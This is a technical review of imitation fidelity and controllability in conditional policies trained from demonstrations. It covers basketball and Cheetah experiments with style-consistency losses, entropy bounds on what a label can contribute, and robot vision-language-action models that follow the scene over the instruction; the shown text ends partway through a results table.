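# Imitation fidelity and controllability in conditional policies trained from demonstrations

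## What does it mean for a policy to imitate well and to obey a label?

In imitation learning, a model learns to act from recordings of behaviour, called *demonstrations*. These can be recordings of people steering a robot arm by hand, online chess games, camera footage of athletes, or the behaviour of other computer programs. The model is called a *policy*, and it assigns a probability to every possible next action given the current situation. A conditional policy also takes a *behaviour label* as input, which specifies the kind of behaviour the user wants, such as "fast", "pick up the cup" or "1500 Elo" (a chess rating that measures playing strength).

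*Imitation fidelity* is how well a conditional policy reproduces the demonstrations, and *controllability* is how reliably its behaviour matches the label it receives. The usual training method optimises only fidelity, and researchers who measured both have found policies with high fidelity and poor controllability. Such a policy might have learnt how both fast and slow players move, but not reliably move at the speed its label specifies.

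### Behaviour cloning

*Learning Calibratable Policies using Programmatic Style-Consistency* (Zhan, Tseng and colleagues, 2020) trained policies on about 520,000 paths that basketball players took across the court in professional games. Each path covers eight seconds in 24 steps. The *state* $s_t$ is the player's position at step $t$, and the *action* $a_t$ is the player's velocity, so the next state is $s_{t+1} = s_t + a_t$. A *demonstration* $\tau$ is the whole list of positions and velocities in one path. A *rollout* is the path produced by starting the trained policy at some position, then repeatedly drawing a velocity from it and moving the player accordingly.

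Behaviour cloning, the simplest way to train a policy, treats every recorded step as a prediction problem with a known answer. The player stood here; what did the player do next? For one demonstration of $T$ steps the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\tau,\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the action the player really took. A step to which the policy gave probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, a probability of one half adds 0.69, and one in a hundred adds 4.6. Training changes the policy's parameters so as to bring down the average over all demonstrations. Velocities are continuous, so for the basketball player $\pi$ is a density and not a probability. Densities can exceed one, which is why this *negative log-density* can fall below zero (the basketball policies score close to −8 per step).

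There is a theoretical reason to trust this loss. Let $P^{\pi}$ be the distribution over whole rollouts of a policy $\pi$, and suppose that the demonstrator's own policy $\pi^\star$ is one of a finite set $\Pi$ of candidates. If $\hat\pi$ is the candidate with the lowest loss on $n$ demonstrations, then, as *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) proves, with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$D_H^2\left(P^{\hat\pi}, P^{\pi^\star}\right) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

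The left-hand side is the squared Hellinger distance, which is zero when two distributions coincide, so with enough demonstrations the policy produces whole paths like the demonstrator's, not just plausible single steps. A neural network trained on a few hundred demonstrations may be far from that limit. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) describe the usual problem in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning. A small error takes the policy into a state that no demonstration covers, which makes its next prediction worse.

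### Where labels come from

A conditional policy learns from the same loss, with the label $y$ as an extra input:

$$\mathcal{L}(\tau,\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, y)$$

During training, $y$ is the demonstration's own label. Using $y$ lowers the loss wherever $y$ helps predict the next action. The loss has no term that measures whether a rollout under $y$ has the property that $y$ names.

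Some labels come with the data, such as the players' ratings in online chess games. Maia-2, a model that predicts human moves, sorts these ratings into 11 Elo categories and turns each category into a learned vector. As *Playing Dumb* (2026) describes, it takes in one vector for the player to move and one for the opponent. The original Maia had no such input and was a family of nine separate models, each for players in a given rating range, according to *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024). An achieved score can also serve as a label. Decision Transformer, one of the models in Gao and colleagues' survey, takes as its label the total reward that the rest of the episode should bring. In training, this is the reward the recorded episode brought from that point on. After training, it is the total the user requests minus the reward the policy has already received.

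For robots, the label is usually a written instruction, typically one sentence for the whole episode. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, describes a model trained with several kinds of label at once. These are instructions for the task and the current subtask, the episode's length in bins of 500 steps as a measure of speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and a mark on segments that contain a mistake. Human annotators supplied the quality scores and mistake marks. The labels were meant to let the model learn from poor recordings as well as good ones. A clumsy episode enters the training data with a low score, and the operator later requests a high one.

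Zhan and colleagues obtained their labels from code. A *labelling function* is a short program that reads a path and returns its label, and for the player's displacement it is

$$\lambda(\tau) = \mathbb{1}\{\lVert s_{T+1} - s_1 \rVert_2 > c\}$$

The function measures the straight-line distance between the first and last positions and returns 1 if it exceeds a threshold $c$, and 0 otherwise. With $c$ at 20 feet, a player who sprints 30 feet and runs back gets a 0. Similar functions measured the player's average speed, the distance from the final position to a fixed point such as the basket, the average direction of travel and the curvature of the path. These functions can label half a million paths with very little effort and, more important for what follows, they can also label rollouts.

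A single label for a whole path can be too coarse, since a runner may be slow at first and fast later. *Offline Reinforcement Learning of High-Quality Behaviors Under Robust Style Alignment* (Petitbois, Portelas and Lamprier, 2026) therefore applies labelling functions to short windows, so that every step has its own label.

### Four types of policy

The formulas above don't specify what type of model computes $\pi$. Most work on conditional imitation uses one of four types, or *policy classes*.

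A recurrent network processes a path one step at a time and keeps a vector that summarises the steps so far. For the basketball player, it takes the label as an additional input and outputs a mean and a spread for the next velocity.

A conditional variational autoencoder adds a hidden variable $z$, a short vector that represents whatever distinguishes one demonstration from another. During training, an encoder network takes in the entire demonstration and outputs a $z$, and a decoder predicts the actions from $z$, the state and the label. A second term in the loss keeps the encoder's outputs close to a fixed distribution, so that the policy can draw $z$ from that distribution during a rollout, when there is no demonstration to encode.

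An autoregressive transformer represents behaviour as a sequence of discrete tokens, such as chess moves or finely divided joint movements, and predicts each token from the label and the tokens before it. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of these predicted probabilities, so the imitation loss can be computed exactly.

A diffusion policy starts from random noise and turns it into a sequence of actions through repeated small corrections. During training, its network learns these corrections by removing noise added to demonstrated actions. In flow matching, a closely related method, the network learns which direction to move to get from noise to actions. With either method, a user can strengthen the label's influence after training using a technique called guidance.

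### Two different tests

A fidelity score measures how well a policy predicts the recorded actions in demonstrations it has not seen, given the recorded state and true label at every step. One such score is the negative log-density of the recorded action. Chess researchers commonly use move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the model predicts the human's move. Roboticists often use the average distance between predicted and demonstrated actions.

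These scores are hard to compare between policy classes. For variational autoencoders, Zhan and colleagues report how well the decoder reconstructs a path after the encoder has processed all of it. Ai and colleagues point out that flow matching optimises only an approximate lower bound on the log-likelihood. The training loss of a diffusion or flow policy measures how well the policy repairs corrupted actions, and it can rise even as the policy's final actions improve. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) tracked this loss and the error of the output actions on 25 held-out demonstrations of a robot arm picking up a ball. During training, the loss rose two- to five-fold while the action error fell by up to 29%.

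Controllability needs rollouts. The tester picks a label, puts the policy in a starting state, lets it run, and applies the labelling function to the result. *Style-consistency* is the share of rollouts that come back with the requested label:

$$\Pr_{\,y \sim p(y),\ \tau \sim \pi(\cdot \mid y)}\left[\lambda(\tau) = y\right]$$

The tester draws requests from the distribution $p(y)$. The simplest choice for $p(y)$ is the frequency of each label in the demonstrations. If the user requests several labels at once, such as "slow" and "ends near the basket", Zhan and colleagues count a rollout as correct only if it matches all of them. Petitbois and colleagues measure the share of time steps that have the requested label, so a rollout that is fast for half its length gets partial credit when the request is "fast".

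In the court example, suppose that half the recorded paths are labeled "far" and half "near". Ten steps into a recorded run, the fidelity test gives the policy the player's true position, the label "far", and perhaps the player's recent motion. The policy predicts the next velocity, but the test then moves to the position the real player reached at step eleven, so the policy's errors never affect the player's position. In the controllability test, the policy's own predictions determine every position after the first, and the result depends only on where the player stands after 24 steps. The requested label may also differ from what the real player did, such as "near" from a spot where the recorded player ran far.

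Two hypothetical policies show how much imitation and style-consistency scores can differ. The first predicts velocities very accurately from position and recent motion but ignores the label. Its paths look like those of real players, and half of them match the requested label. The second moves the player one foot per step in a straight line when the label is "far" and keeps the player still when it is "near". With the threshold at 20 feet, its style-consistency is 100%, but it assigns almost no density to the curving paths that real players take.

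The first policy's 50% is what a policy with no control would score. When the tester requests each of $k$ labels equally often, and every rollout has exactly one of them, a policy that does not use the request scores $1/k$. Petitbois and colleagues tested such a policy, ordinary behaviour cloning without a label, on a simulated humanoid. It scored 50.0% with two labels and 33.3% with three, while label-conditioned cloning scored 89.1% and 47.1%. Most of that 47.1% is therefore what chance alone would give.

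### Diversity and task success

A policy can reproduce the variety in its demonstrations without letting the user choose which behaviour it produces. *Towards Diverse Behaviors* (2024), a set of benchmark tasks for robot arms, measures variety by the entropy of the behaviour given the starting state. The entropy is zero if the policy always does the same thing from the same start, and high if it does many different things. Conditioning on the starting state matters because a policy with one fixed response to each start can look varied overall.

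A policy with high entropy may still not match the variety in the demonstrations, because people do not choose all their options equally often. *Offline Learning of Controllable Diverse Behaviors* (Petitbois, Portelas et al., 2025) compares how often each behaviour occurs in rollouts and in the demonstrations. Its distance measure is the sum of the absolute differences between these frequencies, which is 0 when they are identical and 2 when no behaviours overlap. In one task, a robot arm has to pass six obstacles, and the demonstrations contain 24 routes in equal numbers. Ordinary behaviour cloning reached the finish every time but had a distance of 1.917, the same as a policy that always takes one of the 24 routes. The paper's best method had a distance of 0.265 and succeeded in 99.6% of rollouts.

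A low distance on this measure shows fidelity at the level of whole paths, but it does not establish control. The hypothetical basketball policy that doesn't use its label would do very well on this measure because it runs far and stays near in the right proportions, regardless of which one the label specifies.

Low error on held-out demonstrations does not guarantee success at the task. In Cowling's experiments, the policy with the lowest such error succeeded in 3 of 110 real attempts. In most attempts the arm never left its rest position. Held-out demonstrations cannot reveal this failure because the human operator always moved. Part of the mismatch between error and success came from scoring some policies over longer stretches of action than others. But two policies scored over the same 50 steps had nearly equal errors, 4.98 and 5.11, and succeeded in 38% and 73% of attempts. *VLA Adaptation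 with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) describes a similar case with a chess-playing robot in simulation. Of the versions trained on 100 demonstrations, the one with the lowest validation loss never succeeded.

A policy can complete its tasks without responding to the label if the scene alone reveals what to do. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao et al., 2026) tested this with robot policies that take written instructions, in simulated scenes of six objects. With the usual instruction, two of these policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, completed 98.2% and 98.5% of tasks. When the scene stayed the same but the instruction named a different object, also visible and within reach, they completed the new task in 11.5% and 0.5% of trials and carried out the old one in 69.5% and 90.9%. The ordinary success rate did not reveal this because the usual instruction and the scene always indicated the same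 object.

A policy can also become easier to control without becoming more successful at its tasks. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separates instructions about what to do ("put the carrot on the plate") from instructions about how to do it ("grasp the carrot by its green end"). Robot policies retrained with descriptions of the movement in each segment of an episode moved in the direction that a correction specified in about 84% of episodes, but their task success did not consistently rise. Policies trained on the original instructions moved in the specified direction in about 53% of episodes, where chance is 50%.

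## What happened when both were measured on the same policies?

Zhan and colleagues trained policies on demonstrations from basketball players and a simulated running robot, then measured how well each policy imitated the demonstrations and how often it matched the requested label. Policies that only took the label as an extra input imitated well but often didn't behave as the label specified. The basketball policy covered the requested displacement in 72% of rollouts (chance is 33%), and the robot ran at the requested speed in 59% (chance is 50%). Adding a loss term that penalises rollouts with the wrong label raised these figures to 96% and 79%, but made imitation somewhat worse.

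The basketball data had 520,015 paths for training and 67,320 for testing. The robot, Cheetah, is a two-dimensional runner with a front and a back leg, simulated in the physics engine MuJoCo. Its state has 18 numbers and its action has six, one for each joint. The Cheetah demonstrations come from 125 other policies, which the researchers trained by reinforcement learning to run at speeds between 0 and 4 metres per second. Each policy supplied 25 runs of 200 steps, or five seconds, which gave 2,500 runs for training and 625 for testing.

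The five basketball labels had three classes each. The Cheetah labels were speed, torso height and the height of each foot, with two classes each. The classes were about equally common in the demonstrations.

### How the latent variable can replace the label

The main policy was a conditional variational autoencoder, whose hidden or *latent* variable $z$ was a list of four numbers for basketball and eight for Cheetah. The loss for one demonstration is

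$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid\tau,y)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}-\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t,z,y)\right]+D_{KL}\big(q(z\mid\tau,y)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term is the negative log-density of the recorded actions under the decoder $\pi$, given a $z$ sampled from the encoder $q$. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as the encoder's distribution for this demonstration moves away from a fixed bell curve $p(z)$.

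The encoder's input includes the place where the player stopped, so $z$ can encode "ends far away" as well as the label $y$ can. If the decoder gets this information from $z$, $y$ is redundant. In a rollout, however, the policy samples $z$ from $p(z)$ independently of the label, so it may draw a $z$ typical of short paths when the label is "far". Training never included such a contradictory pair, and the loss does not determine whether the decoder's output will match $z$ or $y$.

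The second term in the loss discourages this duplication, because information in $z$ adds to the loss and the label does not, but $z$ could still hold the whole label. The average divergence is an upper limit on how much information $z$ holds about the demonstration, and therefore about its label. For the basketball policy it was 2.51 nats per path (a nat is the unit of information when logarithms are natural), while identifying one of three equally common labels takes $\log 3$, about 1.10 nats. For Cheetah it was 29.3 nats per run, while a label with two classes takes 0.69.

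Checking only whether $z$ follows the bell curve overall can easily miss this leakage. Suppose that $z$ is a single number, that half the demonstrations are "far" and half "near", and that the encoder gives every "far" path a positive $z$ and every "near" path a negative one. If the values are spread correctly within each half, $z$ follows the bell curve exactly over the whole data set, but its sign still reveals the label. Bach, Nguyen Hong and Do (2026), in *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling*, prove the general result that no distance computed from the overall distribution of $z$ alone can rule out that $z$ determines the label completely.

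Bach and colleagues also found severe leakage in a trained model that generates handwritten digits from one latent variable for the digit and another for the writing style. The style variable followed the bell curve closely, yet a simple linear classifier recovered the digit from it every time. When they requested a digit and drew the style from the bell curve, the model produced the right digit 16% of the time. When they instead drew the style from the region where the encoder had placed examples of that digit, the figure rose to 97% without retraining. The same change reached only 41% on small colour photographs.

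An earlier remedy, from *Adversarial Information Factorization* (Creswell, Mohamied and colleagues, 2017), acts during training. It adds a second network that tries to predict the label from $z$, and trains the encoder to make that network fail. If the encoder succeeds, $z$ contains nothing about the label, and the decoder has to get it from $y$. In a test on reproducing photographs of smiling people without the smile, this model removed the smile in 98% of cases, compared with 22% for an existing model of similar design. Both models reconstructed the original photographs with the same error, 0.011, so reconstruction error could not have shown this difference.

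Zhan and colleagues applied this remedy to paths, and it did not help. Style-consistency rose by one point for one of the nine labels in the two data sets, stayed the same for another and fell for the other seven. For basketball displacement, it fell from 72% without the remedy to 71% with it.

Perhaps the second network failed to remove the label from $z$, a common difficulty with adversarial training. But this leakage is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since a recurrent network with no $z$ scored 80% on destination, about the same as the autoencoder's 82%.

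### Training on the labelling function

The method that did help puts the controllability test into the loss:

$$\min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathcal{L}^{\text{imitation}}(\tau,\pi(\cdot\mid\lambda(\tau)))\big]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(y),\,\tau\sim\pi(\cdot\mid y)}\big[\mathbb{1}\{\lambda(\tau)\neq y\}\big]$$

The first term is the usual imitation loss over the demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$, each with its own label. The second is the share of rollouts with the wrong label, which equals one minus the style-consistency.

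Gradient descent cannot use the second term as it stands. The labelling function compares a distance with a threshold, so a tiny change in the path almost never changes the label, and the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. There is also a problem of assigning credit. The displacement label depends only on the first and last positions, and this alone gives no indication of how the policy should change its velocity at step five. Zhan and colleagues dealt with both problems by training two more networks before the policy:

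1. A dynamics model learns to predict how the state changes after each action. For basketball it only has to learn that the next position is the current position plus the velocity.
2. A label predictor, a recurrent network, learns to reproduce the labelling function's output on the demonstrations. It outputs a probability for each class, which changes smoothly with the path.
3. The policy then trains on both terms at once. At each update it produces rollouts inside the dynamics model under randomly drawn labels, and the label predictor scores them. Backpropagation carries the error from the predicted label through the predictor and the dynamics model to every action in the rollout, and from there to the policy's parameters. A batch of demonstrations supplies the imitation gradient.

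In the basketball case, the final position is the first position plus the sum of all 24 velocities, so if a path labelled "far" ends too close, the gradient pushes every velocity outwards, including the one at step five.

For Cheetah, the researchers also ran the policy once in the real simulator after each policy update and used the result to correct the dynamics model. Plain behaviour cloning doesn't need simulator access, and neither did the basketball version.

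The learned label predictor is used only during training. All the scores below come from applying the original labelling functions to 4,000 basketball or 500 Cheetah rollouts per policy. They are medians over five *seeds*, which are training runs from different random starting points.

| Label | Label as input only | Label removed from $z$ | Mutual information | Style-consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
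| Basketball: speed | 83% | 84% | 86% | 95% |
| Basketball: displacement | 72% | 71% | 74% | 96% |
| Basketball: destination | 82% | 79% | 82% | 97% |
| Basketball: direction | 77% | 72% | 77% | 97% |
| Basketball: curvature | 61% | 60% | 72% | 81% |
| Cheetah: speed | 59% | 57% | 60% | 79% |
| Cheetah: torso height | 63% | 63% | 65% | 80% |
| Cheetah: back-foot height | 68% | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| Cheetah: front-foot height | 68% | 66% | 70% | 77% |

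The mutual-information column shows that the gain depends on scoring simulated rollouts against the property the user wants, not just on training with them. This baseline also trains on rollouts inside a dynamics model, but its extra loss rewards the policy when another network can guess the requested label from the rollout. The policy can satisfy that loss by making "far" and "near" paths recognisably different in any respect, such as a turn at the start, without getting the distance right. Except on curvature, the baseline gained at most three points over the label alone.

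Cheetah improved, but it started and finished lower than basketball. Zhan and colleagues suspect that Cheetah's more complicated dynamics are the cause, and their error figures support this for speed. The label predictor was about as accurate for Cheetah's speed as for basketball speed (a cross-entropy of 0.032 against 0.040), so it probably doesn't explain the difference. The dynamics model's mean squared error was 0.019 per dimension for Cheetah and about 0.00000015 for basketball. Cheetah also had about 200 times fewer demonstrations. Petitbois and colleagues later found a gap of similar size on their own Cheetah data, with 51 to 52% for label-conditioned cloning and 78 to 79% for a method based on offline reinforcement learning.

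### Finer and combined requests

Control became harder as the classes became narrower. In a separate set of runs on basketball displacement, the policy with the label only as an input scored 92% with two classes, 83% with three, 70% with six and 66% with eight. With the style-consistency loss, the scores were 99%, 98%, 92% and 90%. The three-class baseline of 83% differs from the 72% in the table by far more than the seeds differed in either set of runs, so the class boundaries were probably different. Even 66% is well above the 12.5% expected by chance with eight equal classes, so the plain basketball policies did respond to the label, but unreliably.

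The hardest test combined all five basketball labels, each with four classes, which gives $4^5 = 1{,}024$ possible combinations. Style-consistency was 21% when the policy only received the labels as input and 55% when the extra loss was added.

Much of that drop follows from asking the policy to match five labels at once. Five labels with three classes each give 243 combinations, and the mean scores were 32% and 74%. If each label failed independently at the rate in the table, the scores would be 23% and 70%, so the labels do not seem to have interfered with one another. Even a policy that is right 95% of the time on each label will often miss at least one when there are many.

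### Errors in the labels

A labelling function may not capture exactly what its writer meant. To simulate this, Zhan and colleagues added random noise to the measured quantity, such as the distance covered, before applying the thresholds. They trained basketball policies on the resulting labels and scored the rollouts with the noise-free functions.

At the lowest of four noise levels, 5% to 7% of the training labels were wrong, and style-consistency fell by 3% to 4% of its original value. At the highest, 20% to 30% of the labels were wrong, and consistency fell by 12% to 21%. In all 20 combinations of label and noise level, the relative fall in consistency was smaller than the share of wrong labels. At the highest noise level, consistency was still about 76% for both displacement and destination. That is above what the plain policy reached with perfect labels for displacement (72%), but below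 what it reached for destination (82%).

This was a fairly gentle test, because small random noise mainly changes the labels of paths close to a threshold, and labelling a 19.5-foot path "over 20 feet" does little harm in training. A labelling function with a systematic fault, such as counting every sprint back to the starting point as standing still, would consistently teach the policy the wrong behaviour, and scoring the rollouts with the same function would not reveal the fault.

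### Failed training runs

Some training runs failed completely, which the medians don't show. On basketball speed, the new method's best seed scored 97%, its median seed 95% and its worst 34%, which is chance. The mean over the five seeds was 72.1%, so a second seed must have scored about 39%. Two of the five runs thus produced a policy with almost no control over speed. The plain policy never scored below 82% on the same label.

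For displacement, the worst seed scored 15% with three classes, 15% with four and 2% with six. A policy that ignored the label would score about 17% with six equally common classes, so the 2% seed must be responding to the label with the wrong behaviour, unless the classes were much less even than intended. One possible cause is the label predictor, which trains only on real players' paths. If the policy drifts into paths that no player would run, the predictor may assign them the requested label when the true labelling function does not. Zhan and colleagues do not identify the cause and leave the instability to future work.

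With 1,024 combinations, results from the five seeds ranged from 11% to 77%, so the median of 55% is a rough figure. The curvature results also differed between versions of the paper. In the first version, from 2019, Zhan and colleagues reported a median of 68% for the new method, below the mutual-information baseline's 72%. In the published version, the new method's median is 81%.

The gain is much more reliable for the other labels. The worst seed of the new method beat the best seed of the plain policy on all four Cheetah labels and on every basketball label except speed. A failed seed is also easy to catch, since the labelling function can automatically score a few thousand rollouts before anyone uses the policy.

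### The cost in imitation

Adding the style-consistency loss made both policies worse imitators. The per-step negative log-density of the recorded actions rose from −7.94 to −7.83 for basketball and from −0.59 to −0.28 for Cheetah. Zhan and colleagues describe the basketball result as showing no degradation and the Cheetah result as slightly worse.

These raw differences are hard to judge, partly because a basketball action has two numbers and a Cheetah action has six. Both policies output a bell curve for each number. When the width of that curve matches the policy's typical error, an error 1% larger on one number adds about 0.01 to the loss. An increase of 0.11 over two numbers then corresponds to errors about 6% larger on each, and an increase of 0.31 over six numbers to errors about 5% larger. By this estimate, both policies lost a similar, modest amount of precision per number. The Cheetah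 figure is for the speed policy. The policies for the other three labels did worse, at −0.24 for torso height, −0.22 for the front foot and −0.16 for the back foot.

A policy with no label input had a negative log-density of −7.91 for basketball and −0.60 for Cheetah, practically the same as with the label. Imitation scores alone therefore gave no reason to think that the label mattered, and no way to tell whether a policy given the label was using it.

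Another limitation of the fidelity score is that it measures only how well a policy reconstructs recorded paths, while the style-consistency loss is applied to rollouts. A policy could therefore reconstruct recorded paths almost as well as before and still produce less natural paths of its own. The plotted basketball rollouts look plausible, but a few plotted paths are weak evidence, and the log-densities are not enough to determine whether the rollouts became less natural.

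### Training for longer

Zhan and colleagues repeated the four single-label Cheetah experiments with 50% more training iterations to see whether the policies could recover their imitation quality without losing control. The first two columns of figures below give medians for the original and longer training, and the last gives the range over five seeds in the original training.

| Cheetah label | Negative log-density per step | Style-consistency | Range over seeds, shorter training |
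|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | −0.28 → −0.49 | 79% → 70% | 68–81% |
| Torso height | −0.24 → −0.42 | 80% → 83% | 79–84% |
| Back-foot height | −0.16 → −0.36 | 80% → 80% | 77–88% |
| Front-foot height | −0.22 → −0.42 | 77% → 74% | 74–80% |

Imitation improved for every label, by about 0.2 per step. Control got worse for two labels, stayed level for one and improved for one. Zhan and colleagues think the two declines may point to a trade-off between imitation and control.

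The evidence for one is thin. Every new median lies within the range of the original seeds, although the front-foot median is at the bottom of that range. Each seed's score comes from 500 rollouts and is uncertain by about two points, so a change of three points in either direction means little. Only the fall in the speed score stands out. Judging by the published mean and range, one of the five original seeds scored 70% or less on speed, and at least three did after longer training. That is suggestive, but speed is only one of four labels, and the changes in the other three average zero.

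The objective gives another reason for doubt. It adds the imitation loss of a whole run to the label loss, and the published settings list no weight to balance them. In the 2019 version, which gives losses per run, Zhan and colleagues report −118 for the plain Cheetah policy and −55 for the one with the style-consistency loss, a difference of 63. The label loss is much smaller. A label predictor that gives two classes equal probability contributes 0.69, and even frequent confident mistakes would be unlikely to raise the average to near 63.

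If the code adds the terms as the formula does, the plain policy would almost certainly have scored better on the combined objective than the speed policy, which was trained on it. The speed policy therefore had not reached the best compromise between the two aims, and at least part of its poorer imitation came from unfinished training. The longer run supports this, since the speed policy's imitation loss fell from −55 to −97, closing two-thirds of the gap with the plain policy. The difference in scale between the two terms could also explain why control of speed declined, because a gain of 42 on the imitation term far outweighs the loss of a fraction of a point on the speed term.

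A direct test would weight the style-consistency term, train policies at several weights until they stop improving, and plot imitation fidelity against controllability. Zhan's doctoral thesis, *New Algorithms for Programmatic Deep Learning with Applications to Behavior Modeling* (2022), repeats the 2020 results and again leaves the trade-off to future work.

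## Why can a policy fit the demonstrations closely and still ignore the label?

A label lowers the imitation loss only if it gives information about the next action that the current state does not. When the state gives nearly all of that information, a policy that ignores the label has almost the same loss as one that uses it. This is clearest in robots that take written instructions.

### The most a label can contribute

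Let $p(a\mid s,y)$ be the distribution of actions that follow state $s$ and label $y$ in the demonstrations. The average loss of a conditional policy splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log\pi(a\mid s,y)\right]=H(a\mid s,y)+\mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid s,y)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s,y)\big)\right]$$

The first part, the conditional entropy, is the uncertainty about the action that remains for someone who knows both the state and the label. It depends only on the demonstrations, so training cannot reduce it. The second part measures how far the policy's actions differ from the demonstrators', and it is zero only when the two distributions match. The lowest loss that any policy can reach with the label is therefore $H(a\mid s,y)$. By the same argument, the lowest loss without the label is $H(a\mid s)$. The gap between them is the *conditional mutual information* of action and label:

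$$I(a;y\mid s)=H(a\mid s)-H(a\mid s,y)$$

This quantity is symmetric. What the label tells us about the action equals what the action tells us about the label, so

$$I(a;y\mid s)=H(y\mid s)-H(y\mid s,a)\le H(y\mid s)$$

The inequality holds because the entropy of a label from a finite list cannot be negative. $H(y\mid s)$ measures how uncertain the label is when only the state is known. It is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, if two labels are equally common in a state, 0.056 nats if one of them accounts for 99 of every 100 demonstrations, and zero if the state occurs with only one label. In that last case, a policy with no label input can reach the same loss as a policy that receives the label.

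The limit on how much the label can reduce the loss does not grow with the length of the path. Suppose the policy receives the path so far, and the label affects the path only through the actions. The reductions at individual steps then add up to the information the whole path holds about the label, which is at most $H(y\mid s_1)$, the uncertainty about the label at the start. A label that selects one of two equally common behaviours can therefore reduce the loss by at most 0.69 nats per path, whether the path has 24 steps or 2,400. Imprecise movement, by contrast, adds to the loss at every step.

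### A path with one fork

For example, a player might move for 24 steps, with two numbers per action as in the basketball data. At one step, half the demonstrations go left and half go right, and the label records which. Before that step all the demonstrations look alike, and after it the player's position shows which way the player went, so the label matters only at that step.

A policy that ignores the label but reproduces everything else exactly assigns probability 1/2 to each branch at the fork. This adds $-\ln(1/2)=0.69$ nats to the loss on each path, and the policy's rollouts take the requested branch half the time.

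Another policy always takes the requested branch, but the random spread of its velocities is 30% too wide. For a bell curve that is $r$ times too wide, the extra loss per number is

$$\ln r+\frac{1}{2r^2}-\frac{1}{2}$$

With $r=1.3$ this is 0.058 nats. A path has 48 such numbers, so the policy loses about 2.8 nats per path. If the branches are far enough apart that the extra spread doesn't matter, its control is still 100%.

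The policy with no control has an imitation loss 2.1 nats lower than the other policy's. The two losses would be equal if the second policy's spread were only 13% too wide.

These amounts are close to those in Zhan and colleagues' basketball experiments. Over 24 steps, the 2.8 nats come to 0.12 per step, and their policy lost 0.11 per step when they added the style-consistency loss. The 0.69 nats come to 0.03 per step, which was also the difference between their policies with and without the label. The comparison is rough because their latent variable could also encode the label.

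A policy that takes the requested branch with the right spread would have a lower loss than either of these. The imitation loss therefore favours using the label, but only slightly, and a training run that stops short of the optimum may have improved precision instead. The bound also doesn't show how quickly a policy will learn to use the label. The full 0.69 nats come from one step, and a network may learn such a concentrated signal quickly.

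### Instructions that the scene gives away

A *vision-language-action model* is a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction as input. Developers usually build one by taking a model already trained on images and text and adding a network that produces actions. The image is the main part of the state, and the instruction is the label.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, applied the bound to these models. A recording may have hundreds of frames but only one instruction, and recordings with different instructions rarely contain similar frames. A single frame therefore nearly always determines the instruction. If a drawer is in view, for instance, the instruction probably concerns opening or closing it. When $H(y\mid s)$ is at most some small $\varepsilon$, the lowest losses with and without the instruction satisfy

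$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{with}}\le\mathcal{L}_{\text{without}}\le\mathcal{L}_{\text{with}}+\varepsilon$$

The size of $\varepsilon$ depends on whether the same image occurs with different instructions, so having many frames per instruction does not by itself make it small. Even if a laboratory records ten tasks in one scene, only the opening frames are ambiguous. Once the arm is moving toward a bowl, for example, the image shows which task is under way, and most frames come after that point.

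Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, derived the same bound and attributed the problem to laboratories collecting data by having an operator repeat one task many times in a fixed scene. To test how well a policy could perform from images alone, they trained one without the instructions and compared it with the standard version. One of their benchmarks was LIBERO, a simulation with four suites of ten tasks each, in which a robot arm handles household objects.

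| LIBERO suite | Success with instructions | Success with images only |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the Spatial, Object and Long suites, each scene belongs to one task, and the image-only policy does almost as well as the standard one, which also receives the instruction. In the Goal suite, all ten tasks share a scene, so the uncertainty about the instruction at the start of an episode is about $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats. There the image-only policy succeeds about as often as one that picks a task at random, while the standard policy scores 97.4%. Ordinary behaviour cloning therefore learns to use the instruction when the scene does not determine the task.

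On RoboCasa, a benchmark of 24 simulated tabletop tasks for a humanoid robot, the image-only policy succeeded in 44.7% of trials and the standard policy in 47.8%.

These results show that the data allow a policy to succeed without the instruction, but they don't show that policies trained with the instruction ignore it. Another experiment by Lian and colleagues suggests the opposite. On two large collections of real robot recordings, the image-only policy reached a training loss of 0.13, against 0.08 for the standard policy. Lian and colleagues call these losses comparable, although the first is about 60% higher. They then ran both policies in SimplerEnv, a simulator whose scenes look different from the recordings. The image-only policy almost never succeeded, while the standard policy succeeded in 55.2% of trials, so the instruction evidently contributed a great deal there.

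### Keeping the scene and changing the instruction

A more direct test is to put a policy trained with instructions in a familiar scene and give it an instruction for a different task. When Jiang and colleagues did this, two policies usually still performed the old task. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces LIBERO-CF, a larger set of such tests built from the scenes in LIBERO. Its 50 tasks include picking up objects that had only been part of the background, longer tasks with new targets, and tasks with objects that were absent from the policies' LIBERO training. The robot could physically carry out every instruction.

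Fang and colleagues counted how often each policy completed the new task and how often it completed the one it had learnt in that scene. They also ran the policies on the ordinary LIBERO tasks with the instruction removed.

| Policy | New task completed | Old task completed instead | Ordinary LIBERO | Ordinary LIBERO, no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% | 96.9% | 51.7% |
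| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% | 94.2% | 18.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% | 97.1% | 69.1% |

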